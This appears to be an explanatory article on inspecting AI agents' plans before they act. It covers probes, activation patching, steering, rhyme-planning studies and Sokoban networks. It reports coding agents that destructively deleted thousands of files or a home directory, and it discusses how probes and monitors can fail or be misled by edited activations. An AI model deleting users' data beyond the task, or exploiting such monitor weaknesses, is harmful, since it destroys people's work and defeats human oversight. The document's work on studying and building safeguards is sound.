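# Inspecting an AI agent's plan before it acts

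## What counts as a plan, and how a model can be inspected

Inspecting an AI agent's plan means finding out what the agent will do, from its written text or from the numbers inside the network, while somebody can still stop it. An agent is a language model or other network that repeatedly observes, chooses an action and receives the result. Many agents now run commands on people's computers. Interpretability researchers, who study what neural networks compute internally, have found that a network often contains information about an action some time before the agent takes it, and people who build safeguards would like to use that time to stop harmful actions.

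Suppose a developer's laptop is nearly full and she tells an agent to free 50 gigabytes. The agent lists the largest folders and finds one called `render_cache`, which may or may not hold the only copy of some finished work. It reasons in text for a few hundred words and then deletes the folder. Four moments in this imagined episode matter for oversight:

1. The next action becomes decodable. Before the agent has written any reasoning, a small program trained on earlier runs can look at the network's internal numbers and tell, better than chance, that a deletion is coming.
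2. The preference stops changing. Early on, the agent would have compressed some old logs if anyone had made it act at once. After a certain sentence it would delete the folder whenever anyone cut in, and that stays true to the end. This is the commitment point, the moment after which the agent's preferred action no longer changes.
3. The text states the action: the agent writes that it will remove `render_cache`.
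4. The call runs. Software around the model passes the command to the operating system, and the folder is gone. This is execution, the moment an action takes effect outside the model.

An agent may mention deletion as one option in its first sentence and settle on it only in the last, or it may write the delete command with no reasoning.

A warning before the commitment point is early, but the agent may still change course, so acting on the warning will sometimes block a harmless run. Between commitment and statement, the agent's text can mislead a supervisor because it looks like open deliberation when the outcome no longer depends on it. A reviewer can read exactly what is about to run only after the agent has written out its command, and only while the surrounding software holds that command back. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* describes an accident in which a coding agent deleted 48,218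 live files in less than two minutes and admitted it afterwards.

That agent had been clearing out a test environment and followed folders that were pointers to the developer's working files. A second accident was similar. According to Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*, Sebastien Guillemot wanted a script to tidy up temporary files. The agent tested whether the script would refuse to delete his home directory, and the test's clean-up step, which reused a variable name, deleted it. A reviewer reading either agent's plan would probably have seen only a routine clean-up. The harm came from the files the command would affect, so a reviewer needs to see the exact call as well as the intention behind it.

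### Three things called a plan

In the most familiar sense, a plan is a list of steps. In lecture notes on software agents, Wooldridge, Parsons and Payne (2013) separate deliberation, or deciding what to bring about, from means-ends reasoning, or deciding how. They use the word "plan" only for the result of means-ends reasoning. The disk agent's plan might be to measure the folders, remove the cache and check the free space. Anyone can read such a list, but the agent may not follow it.

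Interpretability researchers often use "plan" in a weaker sense, to mean information about later output that is already in the network's activations, the internal numbers it computes at each layer for each token. *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 finding by Pal and colleagues that one internal state can carry enough signal to predict several later tokens. A plan in this sense doesn't need steps or alternatives, and may be only a leaning towards one action, such as deleting.

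In the most demanding sense of "plan", a model searches by comparing possible futures and picking one. *CARE Drive* (2026), a framework for testing vision-language models on driving decisions, includes a prompt that requires the model to evaluate the benefits and risks of two branches, staying behind or overtaking, before it chooses. Other prompts call for step-by-step reasoning or only the decision. Because the prompt requires the comparison, finding it in the model's text does not show whether the choice depended on it.

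Evidence for a plan in one sense is therefore weak evidence for a plan in another. If a program can predict the deletion from the agent's activations, then the activations contained information about it, but the agent may not have weighed deleting against compressing. A definition broad enough for most experiments is that a plan is information about later actions or outputs that exists in activations or text before they occur. The agent may produce this information through a search or in some other way.

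### Commitment, and a stand-in for it

The philosopher Michael Bratman (1987) made being settled on a plan central to his theory of intention, which treats intentions as elements of larger, partial plans. On his account, an intention controls conduct when the time comes, and it has what he calls inertia, meaning that the person is disposed not to reopen the question. He rejected the view that to intend something is just to have a suitable desire and a suitable belief. Alonso (2024), in *A Hybrid View of Commitment*, illustrates what that view seems to leave out with an example. You may want to see a film tonight and know that the local cinema is showing it, but still not go because you have settled on reading a novel.

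In *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992), Bratman gives the example of intending to fly home to San Francisco on Sunday evening. He must then work out how to reach the airport. He also plans to meet an old friend that afternoon, so he can't take the afternoon limousine and must choose between a cab and a bus after the meeting. His earlier intentions determine what he still has to work out and rule out some of the options. Bratman gives two reasons why we need to plan this way: deliberation takes time, and we have to coordinate with other people and with our later selves. He must reconsider an intention if he comes to believe that he cannot carry it out. But someone who finds at the theatre that tickets cost more than expected may reasonably go in anyway, even if reconsidering would have favoured a piano concert instead, because reconsidering itself takes time and effort. *Plans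 and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) applies the idea to the design of artificial agents, where a major role of plans is to limit how much further reasoning the agent does.

Philosophers dispute parts of this. Sinhababu's *The Desire-Belief Account of Intention Explains Everything* defends the reduction of intention to desire and belief, which Bratman rejects. Alonso thinks inertia is weaker than Bratman's readers suppose. For example, someone who doodles for no reason will drop the intention for almost any reason to do something else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) also describes a more radical position, that the supposed rational demands for consistent and coherent intentions are a myth.

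Bratman's two features are dispositions, meaning they concern what an agent would do if the time came or if circumstances changed. Experimenters can't measure a disposition directly in a network, so they record which action the agent prefers at successive points in a run and when that preference last changed.

The commitment point is a weaker notion than Bratman's commitment. A preference may hold through 300 words in which nothing new turns up, but that doesn't show it would resist a reason to change. The point can also be identified only in hindsight, because an observer needs the whole run to know that no later reversal occurred, so a live monitor can only estimate where it is. Researchers also use different rules to locate the point in a reasoning trace, and its location can depend on the rule.

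### Where the information sits

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. To choose the next token, the network turns every token so far into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, a step called attention carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, and further arithmetic transforms the result. The lists of numbers, one for each token at each layer, are called activations. The model uses the last layer's output to score every token in its vocabulary. The software then picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

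A reasoning model writes a chain of thought, a stretch of reasoning text, before it answers or acts. The model reads this text back as input, so the chain of thought can shape what follows, but it shows only part of the model's computation. A tool call is also text. The model writes a command in an agreed format, and a separate program recognises it and runs it. The command has no effect until it runs, so a pre-execution check should review it after the model writes it and finish before the program runs it.

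### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a given fact from activations. Esakkiraja and colleagues wanted to know whether a reasoning model was about to call a tool. They recorded many runs, labelled each by what the model went on to do, and took the activations **x** at a chosen layer and token. The probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the products and squeezes the sum into a probability:

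p(tool call) = σ(**w** · **x**), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

They trained a separate probe for each combination of layer and token position, including the position just before the first reasoning token.

Esakkiraja and colleagues scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen run that ended in a tool call than to one that did not. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They report values above 0.9 for two models on two benchmarks, measured before any reasoning had appeared. A probe with a high AUROC can still raise many false alarms when the event is rare. If one command in 1,000 is harmful, and a threshold catches 90 per cent of the harmful ones while flagging 5 per cent of the rest, the reviewer sees about 55 false alarms for every harmful command caught.

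Some readouts need no training. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) describes one, the logit lens, which applies the model's own final scoring step to an earlier layer. This shows that the activations there already resemble a prediction of the next token.

A successful probe shows that the information is decodable, meaning that a classifier can read it from the activations. Sometimes it shows even less, because a probe can score well by memorising which words go with which label, as *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) points out. Researchers test for this with control tasks, in which they give words random labels and see whether the probe learns those as well.

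A probe may accurately read information that the model never uses. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained small language networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentence pairs in the past tense. Tense could not help with the task, because it never varied. They then froze the networks and trained a probe to tell past from present in new sentences. The probe was right 78 to 83 per cent of the time, where guessing would score 50 per cent. Probes of networks trained on the same amount of mixed-tense text did hardly any better, at 80 to 83 per cent. Memorised words cannot explain the result, because the probe was tested on different words from those it was trained on.

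Much of the information had come from the pretrained word vectors that the networks started with. When Ravichander and colleagues started networks from random vectors instead, the probe's accuracy on tense fell to between 60 and 63 per cent. A probe on the disk agent could likewise predict deletion because the activations encode the presence of the word "cache" in the prompt, even though the choice to delete depends on something else.

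### Forced answering

In forced answering, the experimenter cuts off the disk agent's reasoning, for example after the third sentence, and makes it act at once. Doing this several times after every sentence shows what the agent would have done at each stage, such as compress, compress, delete, delete, delete. The method needs no access to activations, and because it measures behaviour, it is a natural way to find a commitment point.

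A weakness of this method is that interrupting the model puts it in a situation the uninterrupted run never contained, so it may work out an answer only because it was asked for one. An early, stable answer also doesn't prove that the later reasoning was worthless. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) compares four reasoning models' decisions to refuse or comply, with and without thinking. Later thinking rarely changed the course set by even a very short opening, and no model consistently got better at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. The paper also warns against treating an early decision as a failure in itself, since the right response to some requests is obvious.

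### Activation patching

To learn whether a piece of information causes the action, researchers have to change it. In activation patching, they run the model on two inputs, copy activations from one run into the other, and see whether the output changes. With the disk agent, one prompt might say that the folder has a backup and the other that it does not. If copying the activations at one layer and token changes the output from "delete" to "ask first", those activations are enough to change the agent's choice.

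Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, used the method on networks small enough to check. Their two-layer models complete strings of nested brackets, in which each closing bracket must match the most recent one still open. The researchers corrupted a run, then restored the correct activations at one stage after another. Restoring them at or after the second layer's attention step corrected every answer, while restoring them earlier corrected none. Cutting the attention link from the closing bracket to its partner lowered accuracy on distant pairs by about 97 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points for cutting a random link.

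A probe could also read how deeply the brackets were nested, but removing that information from the activations did not reduce accuracy in the harder versions of the model. Further interventions by Sharma and colleagues suggested that the attention step still uses the directions that encode depth when it computes where to attend. Unchanged accuracy after a removal is therefore limited evidence that a model ignores the information, because a network may hold it in more than one form.

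A model can also use information that a probe barely detects. In an image model that counts objects, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) finds middle-layer activations that affect the model's count, even though a probe can decode the count from them only weakly. In the final layer, the probe decodes the count well from activations that no longer affect the output. A probe's failure to find a plan therefore does not show that the model has none.

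### Steering

Steering adds a chosen direction to the activations to push the model towards a behaviour. Esakkiraja and colleagues averaged the activations before runs that ended in a tool call, did the same for runs that did not, and subtracted one average from the other. With **v** for that difference and α for the strength of the push, the altered activations are

**h**′ = **h** + α**v**.

A positive α pushes the model towards calling a tool, and a negative α pushes it away. At the strongest setting on one benchmark, Qwen3-4B switched to calling a tool in 62 per cent of the cases where it had not called one, and dropped the call in 49 per cent of the cases where it had. For GLM-Z1-9B, the figures on the same benchmark were only 21 and 11 per cent. As a control, the researchers added a direction of similar size taken from an unrelated true-or-false task, and no decisions changed.

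The control is needed because a hard enough push in any direction might disturb a network. With the control, the experiment shows that this particular direction can change the action. It is harder to say whether the model uses the same direction to choose an action without steering, since the push may create a state that the network would never reach by itself.

A probe's direction can also mix features that the model uses with features that it does not. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) analyses a probe that distinguishes true from false statements in Gemma-2-9B while the model is under instructions to answer deceptively. The study used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations into many features. Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the model's answer flipped between 13 and 27 per cent of answers, depending on how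 many features were removed. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6 per cent, and removing random features flipped 1 per cent. In a test on 800 statements, 86 answers changed from True to False and 4 from False to True, and the model became no more accurate.

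## How language models choose a rhyme before writing the line

Rhyming couplets are a convenient place to look for a plan, because the end of the first line limits how the second can end. A language model could write whatever makes sense and look for a rhyme only when it reaches the last word, or it could pick the last word first and write a line that leads there. Both methods can produce a good couplet, so researchers have to look inside the network to tell which one the model used.

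In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) studied rhyming in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model the company released in October 2024. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They had expected the model to improvise the rhyme when it reached the end of the line.

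The researchers' main tool was a second network that approximates Haiku but computes with 30 million features, units that often respond to one recognisable concept. They used this network to draw an attribution graph, a diagram of how features strengthen or weaken other features on the way to an output. The graph describes the second network, so it supplies only hypotheses about Haiku, which the researchers tested by altering the same features in Haiku itself.

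The graph traces "rabbit" back to the line break after "grab it", before Haiku had written any of the second line. Features for the sound of "it" at the end of the first line activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break. Since both words were active, Haiku may not yet have chosen between them.

Lindsey and colleagues then suppressed the "rabbit" features. Haiku could then produce a line ending in "habit", with "a powerful" replacing "like a starving", words that prepare for an animal. The researchers also tried suppressing both "rabbit" and "habit" while adding a feature for "green", which they had found in another poem. This changed the last word only when they did it at the line break.

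In a wider test, they injected "rabbit" or "green" into 25 randomly chosen poems, and Haiku ended its line with the injected word in 70 per cent of cases. For example, after "The silver moon casts its gentle light", it had originally written "Illuminating the peaceful night". With "green" injected, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", which makes sense but no longer rhymes. One line listed as a success ends in "a timid hare", so the "rabbit" feature seems to represent something about the animal as well as the word.

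Of these experiments, the suppression test better shows what Haiku does without intervention, because it removes something that was already there, and the line changes as one would expect if Haiku had been using it.

Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. The replacement network may lack the right features, or Haiku may sometimes write without planning. They say that their graphs gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published cases are the successes. They warn that a safety audit using the method would quite likely miss the computation that mattered.

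### Planning forward and planning backward

Nobody outside Anthropic can repeat the Haiku experiment, because the model is proprietary. Training a replacement network is expensive even for a modest open model, so in *What's the Plan?* Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) looked for simpler tests that would work on open models. They split planning into two stages. Forward planning is forming, at an early position, a representation of a word or kind of word that is due later. Backward planning is using that representation to choose the words in between. In the carrot couplet, forming the "rabbit" features at the line break is forward planning, and using them to choose "like a starving" is backward planning.

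Someone inspecting an agent could use its forward planning to learn where a run is heading. If the agent also plans backward from an outcome, it may already be preparing for that outcome in steps that look routine.

Maar and colleagues tested 23 models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters, from the Gemma 2, Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3 series. They used 1,050 first lines in ten rhyme families, such as "-ight" and "-ing". To steer each model from one rhyme family towards another, they added, at a single token, 1.5 times the difference between the two families' average activations. They then let the model write the second line as usual.

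Steering at the last word of the first line changed the rhyme in every model. The new rhyme appeared about as often as each model's normal rhymes, except in two of the weakest rhymers. Without steering, one Gemma 2 model followed a line about a bird's wing with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When the researchers steered it towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

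The test for backward planning took finished second lines, removed the first line and the final word, and had the model fill the gap. For example, a model would see only "And stood for years, enduring every", which had originally ended in "trick". Nothing in the prompt called for a rhyme, so any tendency to choose a word from the original rhyme family had to come from the rest of the line. Every model chose such words more often than chance. With lines written under steering, the models returned to the new rhyme about as often as they had returned to the original rhymes.

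A second task gave similar results. Maar and colleagues wrote questions with answers such as "an eye" or "a heart". When they steered a model from one noun towards the other, the article before the noun tended to change as well. This happened in all 23 models. They conclude that implicit planning is universal and present in models as small as 1 billion parameters.

Much of the evidence for that conclusion comes from steering at the last word of the first line, which the second line has to rhyme with. Steering there may only change the model's representation of how that word sounds. A model that wrote the second line without planning, and used the sound only when it reached the last word, would also produce the new rhyme. The fill-the-gap test is harder to explain without planning, but it doesn't show how early in the line the planning began. Most of the effect could come from the word just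 before the gap.

Steering at the line break is more informative because the line break has no sound of its own, so the network must have moved any information about the rhyme there. Maar and colleagues found that steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B.

In Gemma 2 9B, the researchers also looked for the parts of the network that carry the rhyme into the second line. An attention head is one of several units in a layer's attention step, each drawing on earlier tokens in its own pattern. Two heads attended to the end of the first line throughout the second. In four couplets, copying both heads' activations from a steered run into an unsteered one reproduced between 59 and 93 per cent of the steering effect. However, the heads usually made a difference only towards the end of the line, so even in this model the rhyme may have little influence on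 the opening words.

### What the Qwen models prepare

Hanna and Ameisen (2026) argue for a stricter standard in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*. They count a representation as a plan only if it causes the model to produce both a particular later word or concept and earlier words that lead up to it. A model reading "The capital of Texas" may already represent "Austin", and removing that representation may stop it from naming the city later. But the next word is "is" whatever the capital is, so the model probably didn't choose that word to lead up to "Austin". A probe that predicts later tokens isn't enough to show planning either, because it could do so for a model that only ever counts 0, 2, 4, 6, which takes no planning.

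Researchers studied five Qwen-3 models with between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters. In the first task, the models continued sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where they had to choose "a" or "an" before writing "accountant". The two smallest models always chose "a". Only the 14B model wrote "an" in more than 80 per cent of the cases that called for it.

In the 14B model, features for "accountant" activated features for saying "an". Switching off the planned word's features made a correct "an" less likely. Where a model had wrongly written "a", multiplying the planned word's features by five made "an" much more likely, even in the 4B and 8B models, which apparently have the beginnings of the same mechanism. Neither change had much effect on sentences that needed "a". The models seem to write "a", the more common article, by default and to use the plan only when "a"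 would be wrong.

Hanna and Ameisen use a counting task to address the possibility that the model retrieves "an accountant" whole, as a stock phrase. After "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", the model has to write "is" because the next token will be "1", and "is 1" is unlikely to be a stock phrase. Models below 14B parameters could often work out the number but still wrote "there are 1 dog".

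Couplets were harder, and the attribution graphs for the larger Qwen models show them starting the second line with little preparation. Near the end of that line, features that mark an approaching line ending become active. These features direct attention back to the rhyming sound at the end of the first line and bring it forward in time for the last word. This is close to the improvisation Lindsey and colleagues had expected from Haiku.

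Hanna and Ameisen then tested both kinds of planning. At the end of the first line, they suppressed the features for the original rhyme and amplified features from a couplet with a different rhyme. The 8B and 14B models switched to the new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time. The 14B model finds a perfect rhyme only about 60 per cent of the time without this intervention, so that is a fair result. On this evidence, the two largest models plan forward.

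The test for backward planning used lines written with and without steering, each with its last word removed. The steered model then finished both. If the model had built the steered line around the new rhyme, it should have ended that line with the new rhyme more often than it did the unsteered line. It made no difference which line the model was given.

This seems to contradict Maar and colleagues, whose 23 models included Qwen3 and all passed the fill-the-gap test, but the tests differed. Maar and colleagues removed the first line, so only the middle of the second line could indicate the rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen left the first line and the steering in place. A model that can look back for the sound may find a rhyme after almost any lead-in, so a small amount of preparation would hardly show. Their automatic search also missed many rhyme features, which may have weakened the steering. Qwen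 models probably do prepare for a rhyme, but only a little and late. In a small minority of couplets, Hanna and Ameisen found features for a specific word, such as "night", that were active early enough to set up a short phrase like "in the night".

They suggest that training may explain why backward planning lags. During pretraining, the model predicts each next token of an existing text. If it fails to predict "an", the text supplies "an" anyway, so the model never has to continue from its own mistake. In reinforcement learning on its own output, the model does have to continue from its mistakes, which may encourage planning. That would matter for agents, because developers often train them this way. Maar and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models scored higher on planning than base models, but instruction tuning also improved their rhyming, so it is hard to say how much of the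 gain comes from planning.

### Readable at the line break, but rarely used there

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) compared the information probes can read from a model with the information the model uses. They tested 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, the largest with 70 billion parameters.

The researchers first had each model complete 1,200 couplets. For each token position and layer, they trained a probe on 1,000 of these couplets to predict the last word of the second line, and tested it on the other 200. The line break came an average of eight tokens before that word. For comparison, they trained the same kind of probe on the next token, the first of the second line. That token is closer to the rhyme, so if the network merely gathered information as it went along, this probe should do at least as well as the one at the line break.

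In the largest model of each family, the probe at the line break did clearly better. In Gemma-3, its advantage grew from 11 percentage points at 1 billion parameters to 38 points at 27 billion. In Qwen3 and Llama-3 models of up to 8 billion parameters, the advantage was indistinguishable from zero. Judged by probes alone, the largest models in all three families appear to choose a rhyme at the line break.

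The second step was activation patching. Ma and Rui wrote five pairs of first lines that differed in their last word, such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright" and the same line ending in "fear". They patched activations at the line break from the second version into a run on the first, one layer at a time. A patch worked if the model's next line rhymed with the second version's last word, in this case "fear". They sampled 20 lines per pair at each layer.

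In Gemma-3-27B, the patch worked 63 per cent of the time at the best layer, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 48 to 78 per cent. The interval is wide because there were only five pairs, and the rate for individual pairs ran from 40 to 90 per cent. The effect was close to zero in all the other models. When Ma and Rui patched every layer at once, the contrast between Gemma-3-27B and the other models remained. The table gives the percentage of 100 samples in which the second line took the new rhyme, for the largest model of each family and the next smaller Gemma.

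| Model | Patch at the first line's last word | Patch at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76 | 1 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90 | 0 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85 | 67 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75 | 2 |

In the early layers of Gemma-3-27B, patching the last word of the first line changes the rhyme. Around layer 30 of 62, this stops working, and patching the line break starts to work. By then the network has apparently copied the rhyme to the line break, and the words of the second line get the rhyme from there. Ma and Rui call this a handoff. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, patching the last word works at every layer, so these models seem to use the original word throughout.

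As a check, the researchers replaced the last word's activations with zeros or with activations from a sentence about the weather. The new rhyme hardly ever appeared, so disturbing the network was not enough to produce it. Steering instead of patching gave the same contrast between the three largest models, and in Gemma-3-27B it worked at the line break 85 to 95 per cent of the time in layers 30 to 40. This agrees with Maar and colleagues, who had singled out the same model. Their other exception, Gemma 2 9B, was not among Ma and Rui's models. Their result for it suggests that size alone can't explain the handoff, since this 9-billion-parameter model appears to use the line break and a 70-billion-parameter model does not.

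Finally, Ma and Rui looked for the attention heads that carry the rhyme to the line break. Replacing the output of one head at a time had no measurable effect. They then ranked the heads by how strongly they attended from the line break to the last word of the first line. The top three put between 95 and 99 per cent of their attention on that word. Replacing the outputs of those three together had almost no effect, but replacing the outputs of the top five produced the new rhyme 46 per cent of the time.

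A stricter version of the experiment isolated the path from the last word to the line break. The researchers ran the model with only the last word's activations changed and recorded the five heads' outputs at the line break. Then they ran it again with the original word and inserted only those outputs. The new rhyme appeared 57 per cent of the time, which was about 90 per cent of the effect of replacing everything at the line break in the best layer. Random sets of heads had no effect.

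Ma and Rui acknowledge that an inserted representation might influence the output even if the model doesn't normally use it. Last-word patches fail after layer 30, which makes this less likely. Still, the evidence for the circuit comes from five prompt pairs and one kind of poem.

The results for Llama-3.1-70B are the most useful warning about reading plans with probes. A probe can predict the rhyme from the model's activations at the line break, yet replacing those activations almost never changes the rhyme. One plausible reason is that attention at the line break picks up the sound of the word just before it as a by-product. The probe can then learn which words tend to follow that sound, so it does part of the rhyming itself. *Before the Choice* (2026) argues more generally that when a decoder can predict what a model will do later from its activations, this may reflect a computation in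 the model, relations that the model has stored, or something that the decoder has learned to reconstruct.

Such a probe can still predict well, which may be enough for a warning system, but it becomes unreliable when somebody edits the model's activations. After Ma and Rui's patch, the activations at Llama's line break come from a line ending in "fear", so a probe there would tend to predict a rhyme for "fear" even though the model still rhymes with "fright". Similarly, an engineer who tried to remove a dangerous plan by editing the activations the probe reads could get a reassuring probe score while the model's action stayed the same.

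The same caution applies to newer tools that produce more readable output. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduced a method that turns activations into sentences. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders*, these sentences show a much newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, planning to end a couplet with "rabbit". An explanation in English is easier to check than a probe score, but by itself it is still only a readout.

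### How far ahead ordinary text is readable

Most text gives no sign of where its next constraint will fall, and researchers have been able to read much less about upcoming words from a model's activations on it. An early study, *Future Lens* (Pal, Sun and colleagues, 2023), tested how much of the coming text could be recovered from the activations at a single token in GPT-J-6B, an open model with 6 billion parameters. For example, the model continues "Madison Square Garden is located in" with "New York City". The researchers moved the activations at "in" to the end of an unrelated prompt and checked whether the model still produced "New York City".

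This worked best when they trained the receiving prompt for the purpose. They recovered the token after the next one more than 48 per cent of the time, compared with 20.1 per cent for a baseline that used only counts of word pairs. They looked at most three tokens beyond the next one, and only at places where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly. Accuracy rose from 26 per cent when the model was least confident to 95 per cent when it was most confident. Names of several words were no easier to recover than other text. Much of the recovered text was probably easy to predict anyway, although word-pair counts alone don't explain the accuracy.

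In a similar test, run as a control for their couplets, Ma and Rui had their models continue ordinary passages and trained probes to predict the token a given distance ahead. Accuracy fell steadily with distance. At eight tokens, the probes did no better than guessing from how common each word is, in any layer of the three models. Probes predicted the rhyme in a couplet far better, although it is also about eight tokens from the line break. The rhyme therefore seems to be predictable because of the couplet's constraints, and one shouldn't expect probes to predict the eighth word of an arbitrary sentence as well.

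Predicting the exact word is a strict test, because a model might represent the topic of a passage without its wording. In *Parascopes*, Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) tried to recover whole paragraphs from Llama-3.2-3B's activations at the break before each one. They inserted the activations into a copy of the model with an otherwise blank prompt and had it generate text. They also trained a linear map from the activations to a numerical summary of the next paragraph, which another network could turn back into text.

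They scored each result by its similarity to the paragraph the model had actually written. A blank prompt scored 0.20, and the full context scored 0.82. Inserting the activations scored 0.43, and using the trained map scored 0.55. A blank prompt followed by the first five tokens of the real paragraph scored 0.50, so the activations helped about as much as five tokens of text.

The reconstructions matched the real paragraph's subject much more often than its details. A language model judged that 76 per cent of those from the trained map were at least in a related field, but only 3 per cent shared moderately specific details with the real paragraph. Of those made by inserting the activations, 15 per cent shared such details. The researchers also tried to read an outline of an entire answer before the model had begun it, and often recovered the general subject but little else.

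Some of the decoded information may reflect the current subject rather than the future text. Neighbouring paragraphs usually share a subject, and the blank prompt used for comparison contains no information about the document, so a map that captured only the current subject would easily beat it. Pochinkov and colleagues warn that a sufficiently complex probe could infer plans that aren't there from such correlations, and they leave open how far the signals they decode cause the later text.

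Another of their experiments is less exposed to this problem because the subject changes between paragraphs. They had Gemma-2-9B write about two unrelated topics in turn, such as blockchain and then ancient Mayan architecture, and inserted activations from tokens around the break into a blank copy of the model. Over 20 pairs of topics, the copy's text had an average similarity to the second topic of 0.12 when the activations came from before the break, 0.48 when they came from the break itself and 0.65 when they came from after it. As with Haiku's rhyme, the information became readable at the boundary, just before the model needed it. In a model of this size, a monitor that read activations in the middle of one paragraph would probably detect little about the next.

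## How game-playing networks work out moves ahead

An agent playing a puzzle game may need to plan dozens of moves, whereas a language model that plans a rhyme prepares a single word. Researchers can compare the plan they decode with the moves the agent then makes.

In Sokoban, the player walks around a small grid and has to push four boxes onto four targets. Walking into a box pushes it one square if the square behind it is free. The player can't pull, so a box pushed into a corner stays there, and the level can't be solved unless that corner is a target. A player who always takes the nearest easy push will often block a route that another box needs, so it helps to work out the pushes before making any of them.

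In *An investigation of model-free planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) designed the DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM), a network that might learn to plan without a built-in planning procedure. A conventional chess engine contains search code that tries out moves on a copy of the board. The DRC has no such code and no supplied model of what each move does. It learns only from rewards, usually gaining 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for each box it puts on a target, and losing 0.1 for every step.

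The most studied version has three layers and runs through them three times before each move. Each run is called a tick. The network keeps its activations between ticks and between moves. They are laid out like the board, with 32 numbers for each square in every layer. A layer updates each square mostly by combining the numbers at that square and its immediate neighbours.

The DRC solves more levels when it has extra time before its first move, as one would expect of a planner. A large collection of learned rules of thumb might produce the same behaviour, so later researchers looked inside the network.

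### Reading a route from the board

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) say that to plan, an agent must form sequences of possible future actions, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and act on the result. This is close to the demanding sense of a plan, in which a model compares possible futures.

They trained probes to read two facts about each square. One is whether the agent will step onto it again and from which direction, and the other is whether the agent will push a box off it and which way. The possible values for each fact are the four directions and "never". They got the correct labels by letting the agent finish the level and recording what it did.

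The input to each probe was only the 32 numbers for one square in one layer. Probes given the board itself did far worse, so the activations must contain information about the future that a simple probe can't work out from the position. Adding the neighbouring squares to a probe's input hardly improved it, so the network seems to store each part of its plan at the square it concerns.

The decoded values, drawn as arrows on the board, form connected routes from boxes to targets, sometimes with an arrow missing. Over the first few moves of a level, several routes grow at once, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. In one level, the network first marked a direct but impossible route, then replaced it with a longer one. In another, it changed the planned target for one of the boxes.

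The evidence that the network evaluates its plans is mainly examples like these. A measurement over 1,000 levels supports the claim that plans improve with computation. The researchers held the agent still for its first five steps, which gave it 15 extra ticks of computation, and the decoded plan predicted the agent's later moves more accurately over those ticks.

To test whether the plan controls what the agent does, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. In half of the levels the agent chose where to walk, and in the other half it chose where to push a box. The researchers rotated and reflected the levels to get 200 of each kind. Without interference, the agent takes the short route. To steer it onto the long one, they added the probe's weights for "never" to squares on the short route, and the weights for the correct direction to the first square of the long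 route. An edit counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. The table gives the success rates in per cent, with edits using random vectors of similar size for comparison.

| Edit | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's walk, probe directions | 94.6 | 90.1 | 98.8 |
| Agent's walk, random directions | 33.7 | 29.8 | 27.8 |
| Box's route, probe directions | 56.2 | 72.7 | 80.6 |
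| Box's route, random directions | 31.5 | 30.9 | 4.1 |

The random directions varied widely in their effect. Some probably worked because disturbing the short route was enough to send the agent along the long one. In the examples Bush and colleagues show, the probe's directions also changed the decoded plan. Four steps into the level, the decoded plan followed the long route, so the agent appears to have formed a new plan and acted on it.

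### Harder levels and time to think

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) tested the same kind of network on standard hard levels. Their probe for box movements predicted at least 90 per cent of the pushes 50 steps before they happened.

Their edits were much less effective than Bush and colleagues' edits. Changing the planned direction of a box redirected it 49 per cent of the time on average, or 83 per cent if any of the three other directions counted. Changing the agent's own planned direction worked only 7 per cent of the time, or 21 per cent by the looser measure.

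Several differences between the experiments could explain the gap. Bush and colleagues edited a whole route, kept the edit in place, and used levels that had a second solution. Taufeeque and colleagues edited only the square where the box or agent stood, so the activations for the rest of the board still described the old plan. The edits to box movements seemed to fail when they would have pushed a box into an obvious dead end. Once the editing stopped, the network usually formed a better plan and followed it. Deleting a harmful plan from an agent's activations may therefore not be enough, because the agent may rebuild the plan from the activations that weren't edited.

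The study also found that giving the network six "thinking steps", in which it receives the same board repeatedly and can't move, raised its success rate by 4.7 per cent. The network solved some levels only with this extra time. Without it, the network pushed the first box in those levels onto a target about four steps too early. Beyond 16 thinking steps, the benefit shrank slightly.

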